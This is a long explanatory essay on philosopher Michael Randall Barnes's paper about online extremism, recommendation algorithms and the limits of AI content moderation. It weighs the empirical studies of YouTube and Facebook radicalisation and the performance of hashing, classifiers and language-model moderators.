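# Michael Randall Barnes on Online Extremism, AI and Human Content Moderation

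## Barnes, his paper and the platforms' case for AI

Michael Randall Barnes is a Canadian philosopher at the University of Oslo who studies how speech harms people and what changes when that speech moves online. In *Online Extremism, AI, and (Human) Content Moderation*, Barnes (2022) asked what part social media platforms play in violent extremism and whether better software can repair the damage. The companies, especially Facebook, had told lawmakers that improved artificial intelligence would do much of the repair. Barnes thinks it can do some of it but denies that it can be the main remedy. He also thinks the promise itself does harm, because it draws attention away from the thousands of people who already moderate content by hand.

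### How Barnes came to the subject

The paper combines two of Barnes's older interests. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Barnes (2025) lists a 2019 doctorate from Georgetown University with a dissertation on "subordinating speech", his term for speech that contributes to oppression, such as slurs, propaganda and hate speech. He had earlier written a master's thesis at Carleton University on exploitation in developing countries, and in 2013 he published an article on sweatshop labour. He had therefore studied badly paid work in poor countries well before he wrote about Facebook's content moderators.

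Barnes joined the two lines during a series of short posts. He spent a year at the University of Oklahoma and another, from 2021, at the University of Western Ontario. In the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Project Description*, a profile from the Western Ontario year, he says that recent events had turned him towards online hate. He planned to study AI in recommendation and moderation, where he thought it mattered most, as well as the "undervalued human content moderators who clean up what AI cannot yet accurately detect".

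He described some of those events in an interview with the philosopher Jennifer Jill Fellows, whose podcast, Cyborg Goddess, published it as *Transcript for Season 3 Episode 4*. Alexandre Bissonnette, who attacked a mosque in Quebec City in 2017, said the last straw was a tweet by Canada's prime minister welcoming refugees. Barnes was living in Toronto when a man carried out a van attack there. The attacker claimed to belong to the "incel" movement, an online community of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Barnes thought philosophers had neglected the link between platforms and crimes like these.

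Barnes was at the Australian National University when the paper came out and stayed until 2024. He then spent a year at the University of Notre Dame. In 2025 he moved to Oslo, an appointment Stone announced in *Mike Barnes Appointed Associate Professor at the University of Oslo*. He has continued to work on labour, and in October 2025 he and three co-authors had a paper under review on organised labour as a way of governing AI.

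### What the paper sets out to do

The paper appeared in *Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*, in a special issue on feminism, social justice and AI. The editor's introduction, *Feminism, Social Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Fehr 2022), traces the issue to a 2021 workshop. Participants answered a public call, discussed one another's full drafts and then submitted revised papers for double-anonymous review.

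Barnes aims to clarify how AI, and algorithms more broadly, contribute to radicalisation that ends in violence. He argues that technical fixes such as better AI will not solve this problem, for both social and technical reasons. He also argues that when companies like Meta and Google say they prefer technical fixes, this works as propaganda that erases the labour of human moderators and conceals the harm that work does to them.

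Barnes uses "AI" broadly, to include crude filters as well as systems that learn from data, so a claim about one may not hold for the other. He admits in a footnote that "automated decision systems" would be a better term, though still imprecise, and that he keeps "AI" partly to mimic the companies' rhetoric.

Few scholars seem to have discussed the paper in print. Fehr, writing as an editor introducing a contributor, summarises it in a paragraph, places it among the issue's studies of harms that AI perpetuates, and notes that Barnes asks for human moderators to have a say in how platforms tackle radicalisation. The Fellows interview also mentions the paper, and MINT Lab, Barnes's research group in Canberra, reprinted the abstract in *New Publication*. This doesn't show how much influence the paper has had.

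### Moderation, recommendation and extremism

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a platform removes, restricts or leaves up, and carrying out those decisions. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, lists several options besides removal: hiding a post, labeling it, attaching a warning, showing it to fewer people, or suspending the account behind it.

A post usually comes up for review because a user reported it or software flagged it. Matching software checks whether an upload is a copy of known banned material. Classification software predicts whether something new belongs to a banned category, such as hate speech. Paid human moderators back up both kinds of software by reviewing posts against the platform's rules. Many of them work for contractors rather than for the platform.

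A recommendation algorithm, by contrast, is software that chooses which posts, videos, groups or accounts to show a user. On Facebook it suggests groups to join. On YouTube it chooses the next video, which by default starts playing unless the viewer stops it. The companies train these systems to keep people watching, clicking and replying, because they sell users' time on the platform to advertisers. Moderation and recommendation overlap in one case, when a platform uses the recommendation algorithm to "demote" a post. Barnes's complaint about the platforms begins with recommendation, which mostly promotes material rather than holding it back as moderation does.

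"Online extremism" is the hardest of these terms to define, and Barnes does not much like it. "Extremist" describes a view by its distance from the political mainstream, and he told Cyborg Goddess that he knows of no great way to separate extremists from everyone else. His working definition is that a movement is extremist if it advocates violence for political ends, and online extremism is the part of such a movement that takes place on the internet. His examples are white supremacy, some factions of jihadist Islamism, and the Buddhist nationalism behind the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. He adds that all of them rest on ideas older than the internet.

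This test rightly avoids condemning an opinion for being unusual. It also covers less than the paper does, since the paper includes flat-earth groups, videos by "pickup artists" and several kinds of conspiracy theory. Barnes treats these as possible steps towards violent movements. Whether people take those steps is an empirical question, and a study showing that a platform recommends odd or conspiratorial videos does not by itself show that it recommends violence.

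### The case for automation

The platforms' best argument for AI starts from the volume of content. Stuart Macdonald, Ashley Mattheis and David Wells, in a March 2024 post on VOX-Pol's *content moderation* page, put average traffic at 694,000 stories a minute on Facebook, 360,000 posts a minute on X and 2.7 million snaps a minute on Snapchat. The Facebook figure comes to about a billion stories a day. Barnes told Fellows that human moderators often get thirty seconds to judge a video. At that pace, one person working eight hours without a break would check 960 items, and checking a day's Facebook stories would take around a million people. A staff of twenty thousand working the same hours would have little more than half a second for each story.

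Most posts break no rule, and no platform proposes to have people look at all of them, but something has to find the posts that do break the rules. If a platform waits for users to report a post, somebody has already seen it. This is why the platforms' argument for AI persuades people with no stake in the industry. In a conference paper, *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, the philosopher Behrensen (2023) treats automated detection as indispensable for today's platforms but worries that better detection would also help governments and companies suppress speech they dislike. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Feerst (2022) expects AI's role to grow and argues that even people who want as little moderation as possible will end up having to moderate.

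Speed matters most after an attack. The man who murdered worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 streamed the killings on Facebook Live. Barnes cites Facebook's count that users tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times in the next 24 hours, or about seventeen times a second. Software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before the video could go up, which no workforce could have done by hand.

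Then there is consistency. Human moderators are good at reading context, according to *Slopaganda*, but they struggle to apply rules evenly, and two tired people on two continents may well disagree about the same joke. A program can apply one standard everywhere. (It can also apply a bad standard everywhere, so consistency is worth having only if the program gets most cases right.)

The platforms' strongest argument for AI may be that a machine, which has no mind to damage, could spare people the harm of looking at murder and abuse all day, though platforms seldom lead with this. Barnes quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who suggests that, given what the job does to people, there may be no other ethical way to moderate, even if machines do it poorly. Barnes concedes that this may be true, but he calls its feasibility largely an empirical question and leaves it for later work, a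 significant omission in a paper about harm to moderators.

A newer argument for AI moderation is based on fairness to users. By 2025 all the leading platforms had built AI into their moderation. *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, a feminist critique of the practice, describes how defenders of AI moderation had moved on from arguing that it is efficient to presenting it as a way to let marginalised groups take part in public debate without abuse. The article rejects that claim and argues that automated removal marginalises women further.

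Barnes's reply to the argument from volume also comes from Gillespie. Platforms have grown so large that only AI seems able to moderate them, and AI then lets them grow larger still. On this view the companies are partly responsible for the size of the problem, so it is odd to treat that size as a fixed fact that determines the remedy. The reply has some force against a company's plans for further growth, but it is less useful to anyone deciding how to moderate what is uploaded today.

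### What Zuckerberg told the Senate

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, made the most famous statement of the companies' position when he testified before a joint hearing of two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in five hours of testimony. Senator John Thune asked how Facebook distinguishes hate speech from legitimate political argument, and the full answer is in the U.S. Congress transcript.

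Zuckerberg said that in its early days Facebook had no software able to judge a post, so staff looked only at what users reported. By 2018, he said, the company was building AI tools to flag some kinds of bad activity for staff to review before anyone complained. He cited terrorist propaganda as a success. Of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, AI systems had flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. He said hate speech was much harder to detect because it depends on nuances in many languages. He was "optimistic that over a 5- to 10-year period" AI tools would grasp some of those nuances and flag posts more accurately, but said "we are just not there" yet. Until Facebook could automate more of the work, he said, its error rate would stay higher than he liked.

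The 99 percent is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much Facebook missed. If the site had held 10,000 such posts and Facebook had removed 1,000, including 990 that software had flagged, the figure would still have been 99 percent.

The forecast was also more modest than its reputation. Barnes quotes it through a 2019 *New York Times* article, whose reporters wrote of tools that can "detect and remove" hate speech, but Zuckerberg's answer to Thune was about flagging content, with people still making the decision. In the same answer, he told the senators that Facebook would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. This counts against any suggestion that he hid the human workforce entirely, although a headcount doesn't show what the work is like. The forecast's ten-year period, counted from the hearing, does not end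 until April 2028.

### Where Barnes and the platforms part

Barnes accepts much of the case for automation. He told Fellows that some detection tools are very impressive, that they improve every year and have a proper role. He disagrees with the companies about what causes the harm, what would fix it, and what effect their talk of fixing it has in the meantime.

Companies have often blamed extremism on others. Barnes writes that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook deflected blame onto much smaller platforms. He replies that large platforms' recommendation algorithms "plausibly" share the blame, by connecting existing extremists (his "social route") and by drawing in other people (his "individual route"). He also says more than once that technology is never solely responsible.

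Barnes calls the companies' claim that improved AI will be the main remedy "better AI". He thinks AI works well on material that moderators have already identified but poorly on new targets, new slang and deliberate evasion, so it can only ever be part of the remedy. This is the claim of his most likely to become outdated, since he was judging the software of 2022.

Barnes departs furthest from the usual complaints about social media when he discusses how platforms talk about AI. He borrows the philosopher Jason Stanley's idea of undermining propaganda, which is public speech presented as serving an ideal that it tends to erode. In Barnes's view, promises of better AI sound like a way of taking extremism seriously but turn a moral question into an engineering one and hide the workers the engineering depends on. He thinks they have this effect even if Zuckerberg sincerely believes them.

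Some of these claims could be true even if others were false. Even if recommendation algorithms turned out to radicalise hardly anyone, human moderators would still spend their days watching the worst of what people post. The claims about the remedy and the platforms' talk of AI are more closely linked. Barnes calls the promise of AI a distraction partly because the technology is "not now up to the task", so every real advance in automated moderation also weakens the charge of propaganda.

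## Do recommendation algorithms lead people to extremism?

Claims about Barnes's two routes to extremism need different kinds of evidence. For the social route, where a platform connects people who are already extremists, researchers need to know whether those people would have found each other anyway. For the individual route, where a platform draws in someone new, they need evidence that recommendations changed what people believed, which a list of nasty recommended videos doesn't provide.

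### The social route

White supremacists ran forums such as Stormfront long before Facebook existed, but newcomers usually had to hear about them by word of mouth. Barnes argues that social media removed this obstacle. Facebook had long suggested friends, often people who shared a workplace or an acquaintance. Once it moved groups to the centre of the site, it also matched people by interest, and its software suggested knitting groups to some users and militias to others. Joining takes one click. Barnes told Cyborg Goddess that many of the groups have innocent names. Many are also private, so outsiders can't see what members say. He concludes that Facebook not only gives extremists a place to meet but also directs people to them.

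His main example is QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Barnes quotes the researcher Renée DiResta, who wrote that recommendation engines "nudged anti-vaxxers and flat-earthers to join QAnon groups". This fits the individual route at least as well, since a flat-earther who takes up QAnon has acquired a new belief. Barnes also writes that QAnon's growth "would not have been possible" without recommendation engines, but soon afterwards he says it is "impossible to know" what would have happened if Facebook had not steered users towards such groups. His evidence supports only the second, more cautious statement.

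Extremists and violent mobs have organised on WhatsApp and Telegram, and Barnes notes that neither app relies on recommendations to bring users together. A company that switched off its recommendations would therefore not stop extremists from meeting on its platform.

### What Facebook's own researchers found

Barnes's best figure for the social route is one he gave from memory on the podcast. He said that recommendations were behind 64 percent of the times people in Germany joined extremist groups on Facebook, which was nearly right. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported the original figure in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. It came from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, who had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation,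 "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Facebook replied that it was not the same company as in 2016.

The figure counts joins, so one person who joined ten groups counts ten times. It also doesn't measure what people believed before they joined. Joins by committed extremists would be evidence for the social route and joins by curious newcomers for the individual route, and there were probably some of each.

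"Due to" is a harder problem. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Anyone who counts clicks will credit the recommendation, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. A German neo-Nazi who clicked on a suggested group might have searched for that too. The *Journal* doesn't explain how Lee dealt with this. If she simply counted clicks, recommendations probably caused fewer than 64 percent of the joins. (They may also have had effects that clicks don't capture, for instance if new members went on to invite their friends.)

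Political groups can grow quickly without recommendations. Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook temporarily stopped recommending them. A group called "Stop the Steal", which organised protests over the election, then reached 361,000 members in less than 24 hours with no promotion from Facebook's algorithms, according to Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul*. Facebook closed the group, citing calls for violence from some members. The company still made that growth possible by having so many people in one place and letting them invite one another, but a better recommendation algorithm would not address this objection to the platform's size and design.

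### Why Facebook stopped recommending political groups

After the Capitol attack, Facebook made the pause permanent. Barnes considers steps like this "compelling evidence that there is something here", because they show that the companies have "taken pains to address these issues".

But Facebook may have had other reasons to pause recommendations. It was under public pressure. In October 2020 the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement asking it to turn off group recommendations altogether. The new Biden administration was also unhappy with the company. Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason, that users were tired of political fighting. A company may also drop recommendations as a precaution, without being sure that they do harm. Barnes ought to take these explanations seriously, because he suspects Zuckerberg of talking up AI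 partly to appease lawmakers and investors, and pausing recommendations could serve the same purpose.

Facebook's internal documents are much better evidence than the pause. Horwitz reports that in August 2020 the company's data scientists warned executives about its largest political groups. They considered roughly 70 of the 100 most active American ones unfit to recommend, for reasons such as hate, misinformation and harassment. One group of 58,000 members had "enthusiastic calls for violence every day". The most successful groups had grown by combining very active users with Facebook's recruitment tools. So Barnes is right that the concern had some basis, but the documents describe the groups' content and how fast they grew, not whether a recommendation made any member more violent.

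### The individual route

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces worries about YouTube to 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that its software promoted more and more extreme videos to keep people watching. A year later the journalist Kevin Roose followed one user's drift into the alt-right. Barnes makes a similar case with the example of someone who looks for dating advice, gets videos by pickup artists, and then gets videos promoting white nationalism. The viewer hardly has to do anything, because YouTube plays another video when one ends. In 2018 the company said that recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of viewing time.

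Barnes calls this "technological seduction", a term from the philosopher Mark Alfano and colleagues for nudges that "subtly but systematically induce acceptance of problematic beliefs". The software bases its suggestions on data about many users, so nobody at YouTube has to intend the result. Facebook's news feed can have a similar effect through what Barnes calls amplification. If posts that almost break the rules attract more comments and clicks, an algorithm that rewards engagement will show them to more people.

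Barnes grants that people rarely accept QAnon just because they watched a few videos. But Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users, and he points out that even 0.1 percent of two billion is two million. He chose that percentage for illustration and doesn't know the actual rate. If recommendations radicalised one user in a million, the total would be two thousand. Still, the calculation shows that a rate too low for most studies to detect could do serious harm, so a study that finds no average effect doesn't rule out such harm.

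### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended. The researchers compiled a list of 290 extremist channels, mostly on the far right, from academic work and watchdogs such as the Anti-Defamation League. A second list covered "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's. A channel could be on either list without advocating violence, so both lists are broader than Barnes's working definition of extremism.

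Six percent of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on these channels. About 85 percent of the views came from people who already subscribed to such a channel, and nearly half of the views came through sites other than YouTube. Participants who had expressed more hostility towards women in a 2018 survey tended to spend more time on these channels.

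Chen and colleagues also defined falling down a "rabbit hole" strictly. A person had to follow a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, while not subscribed to any channel of that more extreme type. Three percent of participants did this at least once, and only 1 percent, about a dozen people, ended up at an extremist channel.

This is evidence against the individual route, at least in its dramatic form. Yet 1 percent is ten times the figure Barnes used for illustration, and 1 percent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people. Each event counted was one click on one video, and nobody knows how it affected the viewer, so neither the 1 percent nor the 2.5 million measures how many people were radicalised. Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, partly because they could not track phones. They add that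 YouTube may have shaped some viewers' resentments before the 2018 survey measured them.

One of their results fits Barnes's argument better. When someone was watching a video from an extremist channel, 41 percent of the recommendations were for other videos from extremist channels. This is closer to the social route, because YouTube is recommending these videos to people who already watch them, although people meet each other less directly through a recommended video than through a Facebook group.

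### Bots that copy real viewers

YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who watch them, so we can't tell from a viewing record alone how much reflects what viewers wanted and how much reflects what YouTube offered. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots to separate these two influences. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

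The researchers scored each video by the political slant of its channel and then did a subtraction:

preference = slant of what the person watched − slant of what the recommendation-following bot watched

The result was positive for all three ways of following recommendations, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

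The individual route concerns people who are not yet extremists, so the 32 centrist histories are the most relevant part of the sample. Bots that followed recommendations from those histories stayed close to the centre, which makes it unlikely that YouTube was steering typical moderate viewers towards the fringe. The sample is too small to rule out a rare effect. If recommendations radicalised one viewer in a thousand, 32 histories would have about a 3 percent chance of including such a viewer. Recommendations from years earlier may also have helped form a heavy viewer's taste for far-right videos, but the subtraction would still count that taste as the viewer's own preference.

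The timing also limits both studies. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and it said the changes cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues apply their findings only to the period since then, because nobody can rebuild the old YouTube to test it. In the earlier research covered by Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022), six of seven studies of pathways to extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendations. By contrast, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) used bots and found only a slight drift. On a scale where +1 is the far right, the average recommendation to the most right-wing bots moved from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed successive recommendations. Barnes's account of YouTube may have been fair for 2018 but already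 out of date when he published it.

He seems to have partly accepted this. In a 2024 episode of Cyborg Goddess, he said that research on extremism had become less focused on YouTube, though he would not say the problem had gone away. He noted that some creators had moved to Rumble, a rival video site, so YouTube may only have displaced the problem.

### Newer evidence from X and TikTok

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compares the algorithmic feed on Twitter (now X) with a chronological one. It reports that people felt warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other after reading posts the algorithm had picked. This supports Barnes's claim about amplification. It is only loosely relevant to the individual route, because disliking the other party is very different from joining a violent movement, and the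 paper does not establish whether the feelings last.

Experiments on attitudes have found less of an effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes three studies that gave people either slanted or balanced video recommendations on gun policy or the minimum wage. The slanted recommendations did little to polarise them. The studies test the last step of the individual route, from watching to believing, but only over a short time and on ordinary political questions.

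Barnes's worry now seems to apply most naturally to TikTok, because its feed depends so little on whom a user follows. He told the podcast that TikTok is also hard to study, since everyone gets a different feed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is part of a growing literature on the problem, but one of the papers it cites found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and quickly went out of date. Audits may take less work now that researchers can have AI agents do the browsing, as in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), but they would still show only what platforms recommend, not how it affects the people who watch it.

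### Leaderless resistance

Studies like these examine one platform and usually one route to extremism at a time, but Barnes thinks the routes meet. Extremist videos offer a community as well as a worldview, since creators appear on each other's channels and viewers talk in the comments. Some people belong to such a community without ever speaking in it. White nationalists, who feared surveillance, came to advocate "leaderless resistance", in which followers plan attacks themselves instead of waiting for orders. Robert Bowers, who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted "Screw your optics, I'm going in" on the fringe site Gab before the attack. Bowers acted alone, but Barnes reads his post as a reply to other white nationalists in a debate about strategy.

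If Barnes is right, click records will miss part of what matters, because a silent follower may look like any other viewer until he acts. This makes his claim very hard to test. Barnes says that no algorithm forces anyone to believe a video or join a militia. He claims only that encouragement, together with other causes, plausibly plays some role.

### Recommending as a speech act

In his later work, Barnes asks what a platform does when it recommends something. His 2022 paper draws on an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine that treats amplification as a speech act, which is philosophers' term for an act performed by speaking, such as promising or warning. Barnes adds that when an algorithm amplifies a post, the original author's name stays on it, which draws attention away from the platform's part in spreading it.

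He took this further in a talk in November 2023. According to the abstract published by the Australian National University (ANU), platforms "sometimes become wrongful actors themselves by recommending harmful content". Part of the reason, according to *Talk*, MINT Lab's summary of the event, is that a recommendation carries the values of whoever makes it. Barnes continued to give talks called "Responsibility for Recommendations" until at least April 2025, but his October 2025 CV lists no publication under that title.

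This argument depends less on proof of radicalisation. If YouTube suggests a white supremacist's channel to a man who already subscribes to three others like it, it probably hasn't changed his mind. But on Barnes's view it has still recommended white supremacy, so the 41 percent that Chen and colleagues measured counts seriously against YouTube. Barnes would still need evidence of causation to hold YouTube responsible for anything the man did next.

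Barnes's argument is weak where it assumes that software that predicts clicks also endorses what it shows. Predicting that someone will watch a video is not the same as praising it. Barnes could answer that the company chose to optimise for engagement and to present the results as suggestions. That is true, but it is a fairly weak endorsement. *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing more simply that a platform that amplifies wrongful speech becomes complicit in it. That argument seems easier to defend, since a company can be complicit in what its users say without saying anything itself.

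## Can AI moderate extremist content?

Barnes's doubts about "better AI" were reasonable for the software of 2022, but they apply differently to matching and to classification.

### Matching

Matching starts with a file that somebody has already judged to be prohibited material, such as terrorist propaganda. A program reduces the file to a hash, a short string of numbers that identifies it, and the platform stores the hash in a database. When a user uploads a video, the platform computes that video's hash and checks it against the database.

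Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide from Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes two types of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, so changing one pixel prevents a match. Images that look similar have similar perceptual hashes, so the software can catch a copy that someone has cropped or recoloured. Perceptual hashes compare how images look rather than what they show. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* warns that they can match similar pictures of different things and won't match very different pictures of the same thing.

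Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which companies share hashes. According to GIFCT, nobody can turn a hash back into the original video, so members can warn each other about a file without sharing it. A match doesn't have to lead to removal, because each company can review the post against its own rules. In early 2024, GIFCT's database held over 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 different items, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026).

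The Christchurch attack tested this system severely. Sonderby (2019), one of Facebook's lawyers, explained in *Update on New Zealand* that the company hashed the original video so that its software could find copies. The software blocked 1.2 million of the 1.5 million copies at upload. Facebook took down the other copies, about 300,000 or one in five, later. The true failure rate may have been higher, since the total leaves out any copies that Facebook didn't find.

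Rosen (2019) gave Facebook's explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Some users edited the video to defeat the filter. Others filmed it off a television or recorded their screens, and websites re-cut it to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture. It also banned clips posted to condemn the attack or report on it. This made automated moderation easier because the software can match copies of a video but can't determine why someone posted them.

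Matching could not detect the original broadcast, because there was no earlier copy to compare it with. The live video had fewer than 200 views, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended.

### Classification

Facebook also had software meant to recognise violence it had not seen before. To build a classifier like this, a company collects many posts and has people label them, for example as hate speech or not. The software adjusts itself until its scores fit the labels, picking up patterns of wording or imagery that it can then use to score new posts. The company either removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a human moderator. Lowering the threshold catches more bad posts but also more innocent ones.

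Rosen wrote that Facebook's classifiers missed the Christchurch broadcast because they needed "many thousands of examples" and such attacks are rare. Making the classifiers more sensitive might have flooded reviewers with live-streamed video games. Rosen also said that AI was "never going to be perfect" and that people would remain part of moderation, which is franker than Barnes's account of the companies suggests.

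Barnes credits Facebook for its work in Myanmar, where critics had blamed the platform for its part in ethnic violence. He cites *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020), which reports that after Facebook improved its Myanmar-language hate-speech classifiers, takedowns from automated flags rose 39 percent in six months. So a company can improve moderation in a neglected language if it tries. But we can't tell from the percentage how many takedowns there were, how many were correct, or how much hate speech remained.

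### Barnes's objections

Barnes's main technical objection is that classifiers lag behind new forms of extremist content. He quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that software trained to recognise Holocaust denial can't immediately recognise denial of the Rohingya genocide. It first needs thousands, sometimes millions, of new examples. People also keep inventing insults. Behrensen mentions that far-right Germans call refugees "Goldstück", or golden nugget, which a classifier might well label a compliment.

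The companies' high detection rates don't answer this objection. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie argued that most of what platforms were finding automatically was copies of posts a human moderator had already reviewed. A platform can therefore report a very high rate because its software matches copies well, even if its classifiers are poor at detecting new material. Copies may account for much of Zuckerberg's 99 percent figure for ISIS and al-Qaida posts.

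Classifiers also remove things they shouldn't. A journalist who quotes a racist threat to report it uses the same words as the person who made it. Members of a group may use a word among themselves that would be a slur from anyone else. Barnes cites research that found that some systems flagged posts in African American English as harmful more often than posts in white English. Facebook also expanded into countries without hiring enough moderators who knew the local languages. Software can't easily fill that gap, because developers who lack examples in a language have to rely on translation, which adds errors, according to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026).

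Barnes's last objection, which follows Gillespie, is that users may experience an automated removal as unjust or absurd, suspect the company of serving itself, or feel that they don't matter to it. Gorwa and colleagues also worry that automation makes decisions harder to audit and hides how political they are. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but it would not by itself give the users it still wronged an explanation or a fair hearing.

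### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can judge nearly every post correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because so few posts break the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that one million out of a billion posts break the rules, and that the classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 950,000 posts and wrongly flag about 10 million.

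correct flags = 95% of 1,000,000 = 950,000

wrong flags = 1% of 999,000,000 = 9,990,000

share of flags that are correct = 950,000 ÷ 10,940,000 = about 8.7%

A platform that removed everything the classifier flagged would delete more than ten innocent posts for each bad one. The platform could raise the threshold for flagging posts. If the classifier then caught half of the bad posts and wrongly flagged one innocent post in 10,000, about 83 percent of its flags would be correct, but half a million bad posts would stay up.

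The first set of numbers looks much better if people check the flagged posts. At thirty seconds each, about 11,400 people working eight-hour days could review all 10.94 million, whereas checking every post would take about a million people. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2019, so the smaller number is at least realistic. A classifier that is far too inaccurate to moderate posts on its own can still be very good at selecting posts for people to review.

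### Language models as moderators

The biggest technical change since Barnes's paper is that platforms can now moderate content with large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives an instruction, the text of a policy and a post, and estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. The platform can change a rule by editing the policy text. *Case as Judge* (2026) explains that older classifiers usually needed new labelled examples for each new rule.

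*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the research, reports that including three to five labelled posts as examples in the prompt can make a general model perform roughly as well as a specialised one. According to Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies whatever policy a developer writes and explains its decision.

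This seriously weakens Barnes's argument about training lag. A platform that notices people denying the Rohingya genocide can write a rule against it the same day. Someone still has to notice, and users will keep looking for wording the rule misses, but the company no longer has to collect thousands of examples before acting.

Early results are good but uneven. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read written rules as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. One of the five tests used Facebook's hate-speech policy, divided into 41 categories. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several settings, and it generally improved when it was also shown similar past cases. When Laya was shown past cases, it often flagged more posts or fewer without getting better at telling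 acceptable posts from unacceptable ones.

*Case as Judge* warns that models that follow written rules can also decide differently on the same post after a minor change in the rules' wording or presentation. That is awkward for the companies, since consistency is one of the main arguments for using machines.

### Tests on real posts

Many benchmarks contain far more hate speech than a real platform does, which makes classifiers look better than they are. To avoid this, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a random sample of tweets from 21 September 2022, labelled by people. The measure was "average precision", which is high when a model catches hate speech without flagging much else. The models averaged 87.2 percent on sentences designed to test known difficulties, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random sample.

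Barnes was right to worry about languages. The best model's score in each language averaged 23.1 percent across five European languages and 9.3 percent across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But the top English score was only 10.1 percent, slightly below Arabic, so developers putting English first can't be the whole problem.

Those models were from 2024, and the language models among them were small. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day on Twitter, included GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages. On average, 0.29 percent were hateful, close to the figure in the illustration above. No classifier both caught most of the hate speech and was right about most of what it flagged. GPT-5.1 caught a large share only by also flagging a great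 many innocent tweets.

The specialised classifiers often mistook crude insults for hate speech and, as Barnes had said, had trouble with tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it. The results were again especially poor outside the European languages. GPT-5.1 worked from instructions without examples, and developers have released stronger models since, so its result is not the limit of what language models can do.

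The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2 percent. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review them from the top. With the number of moderators the company had reported, this prevented only 24.5 percent of users' engagement with hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80 percent of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of annual revenue.

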